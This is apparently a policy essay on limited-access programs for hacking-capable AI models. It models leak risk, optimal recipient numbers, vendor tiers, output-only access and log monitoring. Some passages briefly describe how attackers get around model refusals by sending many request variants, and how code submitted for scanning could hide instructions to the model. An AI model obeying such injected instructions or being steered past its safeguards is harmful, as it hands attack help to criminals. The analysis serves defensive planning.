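The defenders' head start ends at different times for different attackers. Ordinary criminals need a model that will do what they ask. Those who could get around GPT-5.5's refusals had a model close to Mythos Preview within weeks. The rest had to wait for an open-weight model, and then find the hardware to run it or a company willing to host it. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer.

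Well-funded states are harder to assess because public tests only cover models that testers can get. In one experiment, for example, Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro that is better at hacking than the one it published. There is no evidence that any government has used it, but a government with influence over a developer could obtain such a model without the public seeing it. States also employ skilled hackers who could find serious flaws before any of these models existed, so a strong model mainly lets them work faster. Defenders may have had a head start of a few months over such a state, or none at all.

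This affects who gains from secrecy. A rural hospital's main worry is likely to be criminals demanding a ransom, so it benefits from every month in which those criminals lack a comparable tool. A telecoms company that foreign spies have targeted for years may gain little from keeping the program small, because those spies have already caught up, and early access matters more to it.

The end of a head start also seems less sudden than many people feared in April. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model. He pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed weeks later. Lambert largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

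He also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and extra steps like this give defenders some time even after attackers have the tool. But one quiet month is weak evidence, because careful intruders can stay hidden for longer. A rush of disclosures also doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers were already using.

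### What Fable 5 changed

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards and Anthropic's first Mythos-class model for the public. A week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for such a release. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Anthropic seems to have given up some precision, since Fable 5's safeguards block defenders as well as attackers.

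From then on, the only help exclusive to recipients was with the security tasks that Fable 5 refused. A stolen login was less useful to anyone who could get around those refusals, as Amazon's researchers partly did that month.

The quality of the public safeguards therefore affects how much a leak matters. CAISI switched off the safeguards on the US models it tested, so its scores for them are a better guide to what a recipient, or a thief with a recipient's login, can do than to what the public can do. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If real attackers had the same success rates, their tricks would work about one time in twelve on Astra, compared with about two times in five on GPT-5.6 Sol. As public models get harder to trick, thieves have more reason to steal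 recipients' logins.

### Widening as rivals catch up

These dates support admitting defenders in stages, starting with a small group while a leak would do the most harm. Someone who stole access to Mythos Preview in April would have been up to seven months ahead of people relying on open-weight models. By early October, that lead would have shrunk to about a month, or to nothing if GLM-5.3 was already as good. A small group is also easier to protect. With 50 recipients, a developer can phone each one about a strange login.

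Anthropic's program roughly followed this pattern. After admitting two rounds of selected organisations, Anthropic opened the lowest tier to individuals on 6 October, about a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public. This doesn't prove Anthropic based its timing on rivals, since it had said in June that it would keep widening access while it worked on safeguards for a general release.

Waiting to widen access has a downside too, because early access becomes less valuable as secrecy does. A water utility that got access in October had at most a month to fix its systems before anyone could download a comparable model, and many utilities can't install an update that quickly. If a developer always waits until a leak would do little harm, the defenders who are slowest to make repairs will start last.

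Admitting defenders in stages still makes sense because some can repair much more than others. A browser maker is worth admitting on the first day, even though a leak would do the most harm then. A company that protects only itself should usually come later, or get early results through a security vendor if the company is slow to make repairs. Access remains useful after the head start ends because attackers will then be searching the same systems with similar tools.

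### Each new model starts another head start

By the time K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, OpenAI was well ahead of both. This weakens the case for waiting, which assumes that secrecy eventually stops mattering. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months building the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

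AISI thinks these results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected real systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated one level lower, "High". The new lead has limits, though. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets. It was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%), so good monitoring may still catch it.

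When open-weight models catch up with one closed model, a newer closed model may give defenders another lead to protect. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued and open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, the best closed models could handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as the best open-weight models could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the February trend, so the difference could be larger.

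A recipient admitted late in one head start, when a leak would do little harm, may still have its login when the next one begins. Anthropic moves existing Glasswing members into its highest tier. Even an update to the same model can matter. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished a cyber range that the earlier version had failed to finish.

Developers can avoid this by treating each major model as a new admission decision, much as OpenAI did when it limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers at first. A defender may then have to keep using an older model just as the threat increases, and a vendor may have to support several models at once. But the developer can use each recipient's record with the older model to decide who should get the new one first. Automatic access would require the developer to decide whom to trust with the new model before building it.

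## When does one more recipient cost more than it adds?

On 13 April, before anybody had reported the leak of Mythos Preview, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* that David Lindner, a security chief, predicted the model wouldn't stay secret for long because so many people could use it. Lindner later said that the leak, which happened that month, "was bound to happen".

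A larger group almost certainly makes a leak more likely, but that alone doesn't determine how many recipients a developer should include. A program with no recipients would avoid the risk of a leak through them, but it would protect nobody. To choose a size, a developer has to compare the risk each additional recipient brings with the defensive work that recipient adds.

### The chance of at least one leak

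Suppose that n recipients each have the same chance p of causing a leak during the head start, and that a leak by one doesn't make a leak by another more likely. Each recipient avoids a leak with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 33% with 40 recipients and 87% with 200. If each has a 0.1% chance, those figures fall to 4% and 18%. A leak becomes 95% likely when the number of recipients times each one's chance of leaking reaches about three, so whether a leak is "bound to happen" depends as much on the recipients' care as on their number. At the rate of the one proven leak from Microsoft's early-warning program, 200 members would have about a 10% chance of a leak in nine months, though the figure would be higher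 if other leaks went undetected.

Each new recipient adds less to this chance than the one before. With p at 1%, the first adds a full percentage point and the 201st adds about 0.13 points, because one of the other 200 will probably leak anyway. The smaller figure understates the risk of adding recipients because the formula ignores timing, and a leak on the first day harms defenders far more than one in the last week.

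### How long the head start lasts on average

To include timing, let h be each recipient's leak rate per month. Let h0 be the monthly rate of leaks that would happen even without recipients, for example through the developer's staff or suppliers. The April incident belongs in h0, since the reported route ran through one of Anthropic's contractors. The total rate is:

Λ = h0 + nh

T is the maximum number of months the head start can last before a rival catches up or the developer releases the model to everyone. Lindner expected China to have a comparable model in five or six months and an open-source version to follow within a year or two. Open-weight models arrived sooner, within seven months.

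If leaks happen at a steady rate, the chance that none has happened by month t is e^(−Λt), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over every moment from the start to month T gives the expected length of the head start:

(1 − e^(−ΛT)) / Λ

This is close to T when leaks are very rare and close to 1/Λ when they are common. For instance, with a total leak rate of 0.21 a month, the head start lasts less than five months on average, however far behind the rivals are.

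### The rule, with an invented example

The total defensive work done during the head start is the work done each month multiplied by the expected number of months. Adding a recipient increases the monthly work but shortens the expected head start. The total grows as long as the percentage gain in monthly work is larger than the percentage loss in expected length, so a developer should keep adding recipients until the two are equal.

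These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. The head start can last at most nine months (T = 9). The background leak rate is 1% a month (h0 = 0.01), and each recipient adds 0.1 percentage points (h = 0.001), about 16 times the rate implied by Microsoft's one proven leak. Monthly defensive work grows as the square root of the number of recipients (n), so the developer needs four times as many recipients to get twice as much work. Each new recipient adds less because a sensible developer admits the most useful organisations first, and later ones often search the same code.

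| Recipients | Chance of a leak within nine months | Expected head start, months | Work per month | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 8.24 | 3.2 | 26 |
| 50 | 42% | 6.95 | 7.1 | 49 |
| 100 | 63% | 5.71 | 10.0 | 57 |
| 140 | 74% | 4.94 | 11.8 | 58 |
| 200 | 85% | 4.04 | 14.1 | 57 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.94 | 22.4 | 43 |

At 50 recipients, the next one adds about 1% to the monthly work and shortens the expected head start by about 0.4%, so it is worth admitting. At 200, the next one adds 0.25% to the monthly work but shortens the head start by 0.32%. The total work done during the head start peaks near 140 recipients.

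At that best size, the chance of a leak is about three in four. In this example, a developer that refused to run a program likely to leak would admit far too few organisations and get much less defensive work done. So Lindner's prediction can be correct without being a reason to admit fewer organisations.

The total also changes little near its peak. It varies by only about 2% between 100 and 200 recipients, and it is about 8% below the peak for a program half or twice the best size, so a developer doesn't need to know whether the right number is 130 or 150.

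The developer does need to know the leak rate. If each recipient's rate were ten times lower, the peak would move from about 140 recipients to about 1,400, because it falls at a fixed value of the number of recipients, n, multiplied by the leak rate, h. A developer can't learn h quickly by watching its own program. At the rate in the example, fifty recipients would cause one leak every 20 months on average. They would have an 86% chance of getting through the first three months without a leak, compared with 98.5% if the rate were ten times lower. Three months without a leak would therefore barely help the developer tell whether to admit 140 organisations or 1,400.

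The assumption about diminishing returns matters just as much. If every recipient protected only itself and contributed equally, the work done each month would grow in proportion to the number of recipients, and adding recipients would never reduce the total head start. That total would rise from 348 recipient-months with 50 recipients to 809 with 200, and approach 1,000 as the program grew. The 201st recipient would gain about four months of head start and shorten everyone else's by about nine hours each, or 78 days in all. The case for a small program therefore depends on the first recipients protecting many more people than later ones do, or on a leak hurting people outside the program.

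In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give a reason why the length of the head start matters. In their model, a developer chooses how long defenders have exclusive access to a new AI model, and a defender and an attacker then race to fix or exploit the same flaws. If both get access at the same time, attacks become more frequent than with an older shared AI model and the defender is hardly better off, because patching takes longer than attacking. For Mythos Preview, the best exclusive period in the paper's model was 168 days, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under an immediate public release.

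That number of days is sensitive to the model's penalty for delay and to success rates that the researchers obtained from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. With one flaw to compete over instead of two, the best period is half as long. Landolt and colleagues also treat defenders as a single player who never leaks. With the invented leak rates above, a planned head start of 168 days would last 143 days on average with 50 recipients and 99 days with 200.

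### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one thing in the invented example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Best number of recipients |
|---|---|
| None | About 140 |
| Each recipient's leak rate is ten times lower | About 1,400 |
| The background leak rate is ten times higher | About 180 |
| Rivals will catch up in three months instead of nine | About 420 |
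| Work grows more slowly with numbers (n to the power 0.3) | About 75 |
| Work grows faster with numbers (n to the power 0.7) | About 240 |
| The value of recipients' monthly work fades by about 40% each month | About 510 |
| A leak also does harm worth a third of the best program's total work | About 100 |
| The developer closes every recipient's leak after two weeks | About 1,050 |
| Work done after a leak keeps half its value | No limit |

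The second change has a developer with leaky systems admitting more outsiders, because each recipient's share of the risk matters less if the head start will probably end early anyway. But even at the new best size, the program gets a quarter less work done than in the original example, so the developer would do better to fix its own security first.

The row for three months gives quantitative support for admitting defenders in stages. In the original example, the best plan starts with about 60 recipients, reaches about 115 halfway through and has about 500 with one month to go. The best number is roughly 1/(2h × months remaining). This plan gets about 10% more done than keeping the best fixed number of recipients. The calculation assumes that recipients do useful work from their first day, so the real advantage of admitting them in stages is probably smaller.

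### Recipients who differ

Real recipients differ in their leak rates and in how much use they have for the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for shaping access to favour defenders, and recommends that developers consider the different roles defenders play. To apply that advice using the percentage rule, a developer should rank applicants by how much defensive work each adds per unit of leak risk, and admit them in that order until the next applicant's leak risk outweighs the defensive work it would add.

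With 50 recipients in the example, each additional 0.1 percentage points of monthly leak rate shortens the expected head start by about 0.4%. An applicant with a leak rate of 1% a month would therefore have to add more than 4% to the program's work to justify admission. A large, careless company at that leak rate that adds 3% should stay out, while a careful maker of pump software that adds 1% at a leak rate of 0.1% should be admitted. The ranking of applicants can change as the program grows, because an applicant adds less if an existing recipient is already searching the same code.

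*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that the first recipients added a lot. It compares 13 large US firms with access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, or about 36 more per firm each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact vulnerabilities, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

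Companies without access also benefited. Many large firms pay outside researchers for each flaw they report. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Giving a major software maker access can therefore free skilled people to protect other companies, a benefit missed by counting only the recipient's own repairs.

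These results are less helpful for deciding about the next thousand applicants. Anthropic chose the 13 firms because so much other software depends on theirs. Disclosures by other firms outside China also rose after the June expansion, but Anthropic hasn't named the 150 new members, so Mosk couldn't separate them from firms without access. Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, although their disclosures showed no sign of a policy change around the launch.

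### Recipients who share a supplier

The formula for the probability of at least one leak assumes that recipients leak independently of one another. Many of them rely on the same login services, contractors and business software, so one break-in may expose dozens of them at once.

Shared suppliers make a leak less likely than the formula gives, but larger. Suppose half of each recipient's risk in the example comes from a single supplier that all 200 use. That supplier's failure counts once instead of 200 times, so the chance of any leak falls from 85% to 63%, and the expected head start grows from 4.0 to 5.7 months. But if the supplier fails, the developer may have to cut off every recipient at once, and intruders can hide among 200 organisations' accounts. Having so many valuable customers also makes the supplier a more attractive target, which could raise its leak rate.

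Shared contractors also change the order of admission. The first hospital that uses a poorly protected contractor adds all of that contractor's risk to the program, while the tenth hospital to use the same contractor adds little beyond its own risk. A developer that vets applicants one by one would miss this difference, because the two applications look equally risky.

### Counting people as well as organisations

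Lindner's argument in April was mainly about the number of people with access, not the number of organisations. Fifty organisations with 100 users each have as many logins as 200 organisations with 25 users each. If most leaks come from individual users, giving access to the 200 protects four times as many organisations at the same risk. If most come from weaknesses that affect a whole organisation, such as a badly protected file server, giving access to the 50 is safer.

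*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to work out how the risk of a leak changes as more people learn a secret. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to test whether claims such as a faked moon landing were plausible. He took three scandals that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and used this to calculate a leak rate per person.

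| Exposed secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Using the lowest leak rate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, or about 1,250 people for ten years. The highest rate is 60 times the lowest. If 5,000 people had logins for the nine months the program needs to last, combining their individual leak rates would give about a 1.5% chance of a leak at the lowest rate and 60% at the highest.

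A commenter, nmrqip (2016), soon pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had applied a formula for a fixed leak rate to groups that shrink as members die. The resulting curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate over time. The results for groups of constant size stand, and the corrected method also suits a program that admits members in stages.

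Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three such different cases. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defense of Grimes's argument about conspiracy theories, which is harder to prove with a low leak rate, but a developer deciding how many people to trust should worry more about the highest estimate.

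The formula also caps the leak rate at one a year, which matters for very large groups. Even with a million people, the chance of exposure would take three years to reach 95%. Adding individual rates, as Λ does, avoids this cap.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objected in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes studied only secrets that had come out, which makes people look worse at keeping them. Grimes also counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, though far fewer people would have known about the program, and this makes each person look better at keeping secrets. The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. His cases included the Tuskegee study, which was hardly a secret of the usual kind because the researchers published their work in medical journals.

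Hagen also argued that a leak often fails to end a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, described the NSA's mass surveillance in 2006, but little changed until Edward Snowden leaked documents seven years later. This objection is much weaker for access to an AI model, because a stolen login works even if nobody hears about it, while a whistleblower has to convince the public.

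Grimes's rates cover only exposure from within, whether accidental or deliberate. They exclude discovery by outsiders, a more important omission for hospitals and utilities. Recipients of a powerful hacking tool face thieves who are actively trying to get in, so their leak rate could be well above any in his table. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, in which Grimes returned to the model, also makes clear that under it a person is as likely to leak in the first month as in the fiftieth. The Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on launch day, which suggests that publicity may make leaks more likely at the start. One early leak is too little to prove this, but a developer could reasonably watch new accounts most closely.

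Hagen accepts that, all else being equal, more insiders mean more potential leakers. But he argues that an organisation can also protect a secret by dividing it up, so that few people know enough to reveal it. Developers can do something similar by limiting what each user can do with the model.

### When a recipient gains from a leak

Some recipients may have a reason to leak, but a fixed leak rate treats leaks as random. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) studied a company that buys details of flaws from researchers and passes them to paying subscribers, as the security firm iDefense did. They compared it with the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a public body that paid researchers nothing and told everyone about flaws for free, after giving the software's maker time to prepare a fix.

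In their model, the company first sets what it pays researchers and charges subscribers. Researchers and criminals then decide how hard to search for the same flaw. Once its subscribers are protected, the company profits by leaking the flaw, because attacks on everyone else make a subscription more valuable. At the most profitable price, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe. The company leaks every flaw it buys, which exposes the other two-thirds to attack.

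Kannan and Telang found that a market of this kind is almost always worse for users than CERT, even if nobody reports flaws to CERT voluntarily. A ban on leaks helps, but the market then does better than CERT only when few people would report flaws for free. The best arrangement was a publicly funded body that pays researchers and informs all users. Paying researchers also discourages criminals, who become less likely to find a flaw first.

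In the model, there is only one flaw and one seller, and the seller faces no penalty for leaking. But a security vendor in a trusted-access program would risk its contract, its reputation and its access to the AI model. There is no public evidence that any recipient has leaked to win customers.

Data from real vulnerability markets are fairly encouraging. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) examined two years of security alerts in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* and found that flaws sold through these markets were as likely as others to be exploited, but that attacks came later and produced fewer alerts. In a later version with the same title, Ransbotham and colleagues concluded that the markets also lowered the risk of exploitation. The companies in these markets evidently didn't leak enough to cancel the benefits, though alert data can't show whether any leaked on purpose.

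The ranking of applicants should still account for each applicant's incentive to prevent leaks. A browser maker that leaks flaws in its own browser hurts itself. A security vendor that finds flaws in products used mostly by its competitors' customers loses much less if the details leak, and may even sell more protection. Two applicants with equally good security can therefore have different leak rates.

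### What a leak takes away

The worked example treats every leak as permanent. That is right for a weight leak, but the developer can end an access leak by closing the account.

If all the recipients' leaks in the example are access leaks, and the developer closes each one after two weeks (about as long as the Discord group reportedly had Mythos Preview), then with 200 recipients defenders would have the tool to themselves for an average of 7.8 months instead of 4.0. The best number of recipients would rise to about 1,050, and halving the time to detection would roughly double that number.

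But a program of that size would have about nine leaks in nine months, and intruders would have access about two-fifths of the time. The formula allows this because it includes only lost defensive work. An intruder with two weeks of access might shut down a hospital or steal a state's secrets, and closing the account wouldn't undo that. Including such harm lowers the best size. In the original example, where leaks are final, if a leak did as much harm as the best program does good, the best size would fall from about 140 recipients to about 45.

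A leak doesn't undo repairs that people have already installed, such as Mozilla's fixes to Firefox. The formula counts this work in full, but it assumes that recipients work at the same pace throughout. If they find the worst flaws in the first few weeks, a later leak does less damage, which is why the best group size rises to about 510 when the value of their work fades quickly.

Mosk found that attackers didn't exploit more flaws at the firms with access, even though those firms disclosed many more. The share of these firms' flaws exploited within a month of disclosure was 1.4% before the launch, and it fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. This is reassuring about the risk of publishing so many flaws, but it is weaker evidence that attacks declined, because the share would halve if a firm doubled its disclosures and attackers exploited as many flaws as before. Mosk also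 couldn't observe whether customers had installed the patches.

The formula assigns no value to repairs made after a leak, and this is the hardest value to settle. Landolt and colleagues give some support for a low value, since their defender gained little once both sides had the same model. But recipients can keep finding and fixing flaws after a leak, and each repair still protects against attackers who haven't yet used that flaw. If these later repairs keep half their value, the total in the example rises with every added recipient, so there is no best group size. A developer should therefore ask what the next hundred applicants could still repair after a leak before deciding that they are too risky.

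## Which safeguards let more defenders in at less risk?

The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* describes three ways to share an AI model that could help both defenders and attackers. Under Promote Access, meant for low-risk models, the developer spreads the model as widely as it can, for instance by publishing it or subsidising defenders who adopt it. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are and controls what each can do. Under Deny by Default, meant for the most dangerous models, the developer limits access to a few closely vetted defenders or, in the extreme case, to itself and governments.

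To choose an approach, the developer estimates how much harm the model could do in the wrong hands. It then rates defenders on their maturity (how securely they can use the model) and on how much everyone else depends on them. More capable models require more mature defenders. In the paper's example, the developer of a fairly dangerous model gives access to security companies, infrastructure operators and software suppliers, but not to small businesses or the general public.

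It is hard to decide whether to give a rural water utility access, because many people depend on it but it may have nobody who can protect an account properly. The paper recommends helping defenders even under the strictest approach to access. A developer could let vetted people use the model in a supervised environment, build less capable tools from it for wider use, or test other organisations' systems on their behalf. A utility that receives a limited tool or a test report gets some of the benefit without a login to the full model.

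Anthropic and OpenAI run programs that mostly fit Manage Access, with stricter rules for a small inner group. How far they can extend access to less mature defenders depends on how much their safeguards reduce leaks. In the worked example, cutting each recipient's leak rate to a tenth raised the best number of recipients tenfold.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program sorts defenders into tiers by the kind of work they do. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's filters block different requests in each tier.

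| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, writing detection rules, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
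| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login | A second login step; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant second step, company accounts | Same, plus single sign-on |
| Devices and network | No stated condition | Devices the organisation controls; limits on outbound connections | Same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| Background checks | No stated condition | Yes | Yes |
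| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier bans some activity, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and damage in the physical world. To qualify for Specialized Access, even a company that operates a power grid has to show that it has permission to attack such systems and list the work that Red Team Access doesn't let it do.

In all three tiers, Anthropic also requires recipients to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model, and programmers sometimes leave keys in shared code or old files, where a thief can find them. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access in its developer console. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through the organisation's own systems and gets a temporary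 pass.

Anthropic's instructions for the upper tiers conflict. The list of conditions requires new keys every week, while the setup steps have administrators turn keys off altogether. Turning them off is safer. An applicant would need to know which rule applies before building anything.

The other December change, phishing-resistant login, usually means a physical key or a similar method that works only with the genuine website, whereas a fake login page can capture a password or a texted code. Phishing-resistant login is probably the most useful condition for ordinary organisations, whose main weakness is likely to be stolen logins rather than disloyal staff.

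### What Anthropic checks and what it takes on trust

Anthropic asks applicants for good evidence that they are who they claim to be. It checks individuals' IDs and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must also document the company's security program, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. The team must also show its skill through certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

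Small testing firms can get early access without industry accreditation. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A criminal could fake some of this, but faking all of it would take time, and that delay helps when defenders' head start lasts only months.

Anthropic's software enforces some conditions after approval. In the upper tiers, an organisation can add only people on the team named in its application, and every administrator in the developer console counts towards its user limit. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses the program's access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

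Several of the most important conditions rely on the applicant's own word that it uses the required login method, controls its testers' devices, limits outbound connections and has run background checks. The applicant may believe all this and still be wrong, since a policy that requires company laptops doesn't stop an engineer from using a personal one at home.

Anthropic therefore has better evidence that a testing team is genuine than that its logins are safe. That emphasis suits the risk of spies posing as a security firm, but not the risk of an honest hospital or testing firm with badly protected accounts. The limit of 75 users makes it practical for Anthropic to ask for technical proof of the login method and inspect a sample of the devices.

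### How OpenAI's tiers differ

OpenAI divides the work between two tiers in much the same way. Daybreak Blue is for checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks and testing patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it.

The companies differ more in which models they include. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red. OpenAI comes close to requiring a new approval for each strong model, while Anthropic gives all three tiers its strongest available model and relies on filters to separate permitted from forbidden work.

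OpenAI's arrangement limits what a thief gets from a stolen Blue login, but it also leaves people in that tier with older models or a newer one that refuses more of their work. Anthropic's arrangement is better for a small defender with a difficult problem, provided the filters still work when someone else is using the defender's account.

Besides checking an individual applicant's ID, OpenAI runs know-your-customer checks like those at banks and considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October, individuals have also needed a physical security key, and a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. When a user registers a key, OpenAI verifies signed information from the key about its model instead of relying on the user's word. Users who later turn off the extra protection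 can lose access.

When OpenAI announced its login rules in May, it gave organisations the easier option of attesting that their single sign-on already resisted phishing. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. This check doesn't depend on an organisation's promise, and someone who copied a key and tried it at home would get an error.

Identity checks can fail even when applicants are honest. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, so those users had to apply again. OpenAI acknowledges in *Enterprise trusted access for cyber*, its application form for organisations, that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

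### Giving customers the patch without the model

Many organisations don't need to prompt the model directly. Suppose a hospital wants help with a booking system that its own staff wrote. Under output-only access, it connects the code to a security vendor's product. The product sends the code to the model with the vendor's instruction, such as to find flaws and draft repairs, and returns only a list of suggested patches. The hospital's staff review the patches and install the ones they accept.

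Nobody at the hospital can type a request to the model, and neither can a thief who steals the hospital's password. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access because it thinks the riskiest situation is one in which a malicious user can try to steer the model. Attackers often need many attempts to get around safeguards. For example, they may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one works, but they can vary far less when a product has a fixed task.

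Anthropic's scanning service, Claude Security, works this way with Mythos 5. For each flaw, the customer gets a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. Customers who want to work on the fix interactively use whichever models they already had, so ordering a scan doesn't give them wider use of Mythos.

For jobs that need more judgement than a fixed-task product allows, OpenAI and Anthropic also accept managed services, in which the vendor's staff operate the model and give customers the finished work. Anthropic approves each service or product separately and requires a named company officer to sign off. It limits products to Defense-level work with data retention on, and doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

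A vendor with 75 users could serve a thousand hospitals, whereas giving each hospital five logins would create 5,000. The hospitals also avoid most of the paperwork, since the vendor goes through the review.

Output-only access can't do everything that direct access can. If the hospital's staff see strange network traffic that the product wasn't designed to examine, they can't ask the model about it. They also can't have it build an exploit to test whether a flaw is dangerous in their setup. Red teams do that kind of work every day, so a program without direct access would be nearly useless to them.

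It also does little to stop a hostile customer from learning about flaws. A patch shows where the flaw is, and often how to exploit it. Someone could submit an open-source library, receive a list of its flaws and attack other organisations that use it. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that customers own, but anyone can legitimately have a copy of open-source code, so proof of ownership wouldn't show what a customer plans to do with the results. The customer would still have to write the exploit, perhaps with a weaker model. Anthropic's claim of much lower risk is therefore stronger for building attacks than for finding flaws.

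Most of the remaining risk is with the vendor, which has direct access to the model and holds the findings for all thousand hospitals. An intruder who controlled the product's servers could replace the fixed instruction, and the requests would still come from an approved account. A customer could also hide instructions to the model inside the code it submits. Anthropic said it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task, but its announcement did not explain how they work.

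A vendor that serves a thousand customers should meet stricter conditions than a hospital. Getting one vendor to meet them is still easier than getting a thousand hospitals to meet even the basic ones.

### Who keeps the logs?

A developer that discards each request after answering it can examine requests only one at a time, so it misses some attacks. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or detection tools in another. Either question could come from a defender, and they look suspicious only in combination.

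Since 9 June, Anthropic has by default kept requests to its Mythos-class models and their answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this lets automated systems look for patterns, such as those of a long espionage campaign. A small group of approved staff can read conversations, for instance when the system flags one, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days. An intruder who spread a campaign over several months might still avoid detection, because the early requests would be gone before the later ones arrived.

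Customers had reasons to object. A month of logs from hundreds of recipients, containing their private source code and details of unpatched flaws, would be very useful to an attacker. Banks, law firms and drug companies also have legal duties to limit who sees certain records. Anthropic admitted in a risk report, quoted by Channel Insider, that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

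Both companies have since designed ways to look for patterns without keeping readable logs themselves. The main difference is who acts on a warning.

With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan them for misuse and signs of stolen logins. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. The company says it has seen thieves misuse business customers' credentials, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring.

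OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer the full alert and sends OpenAI only its category and severity. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI doesn't see the underlying requests unless the customer chooses to share them.

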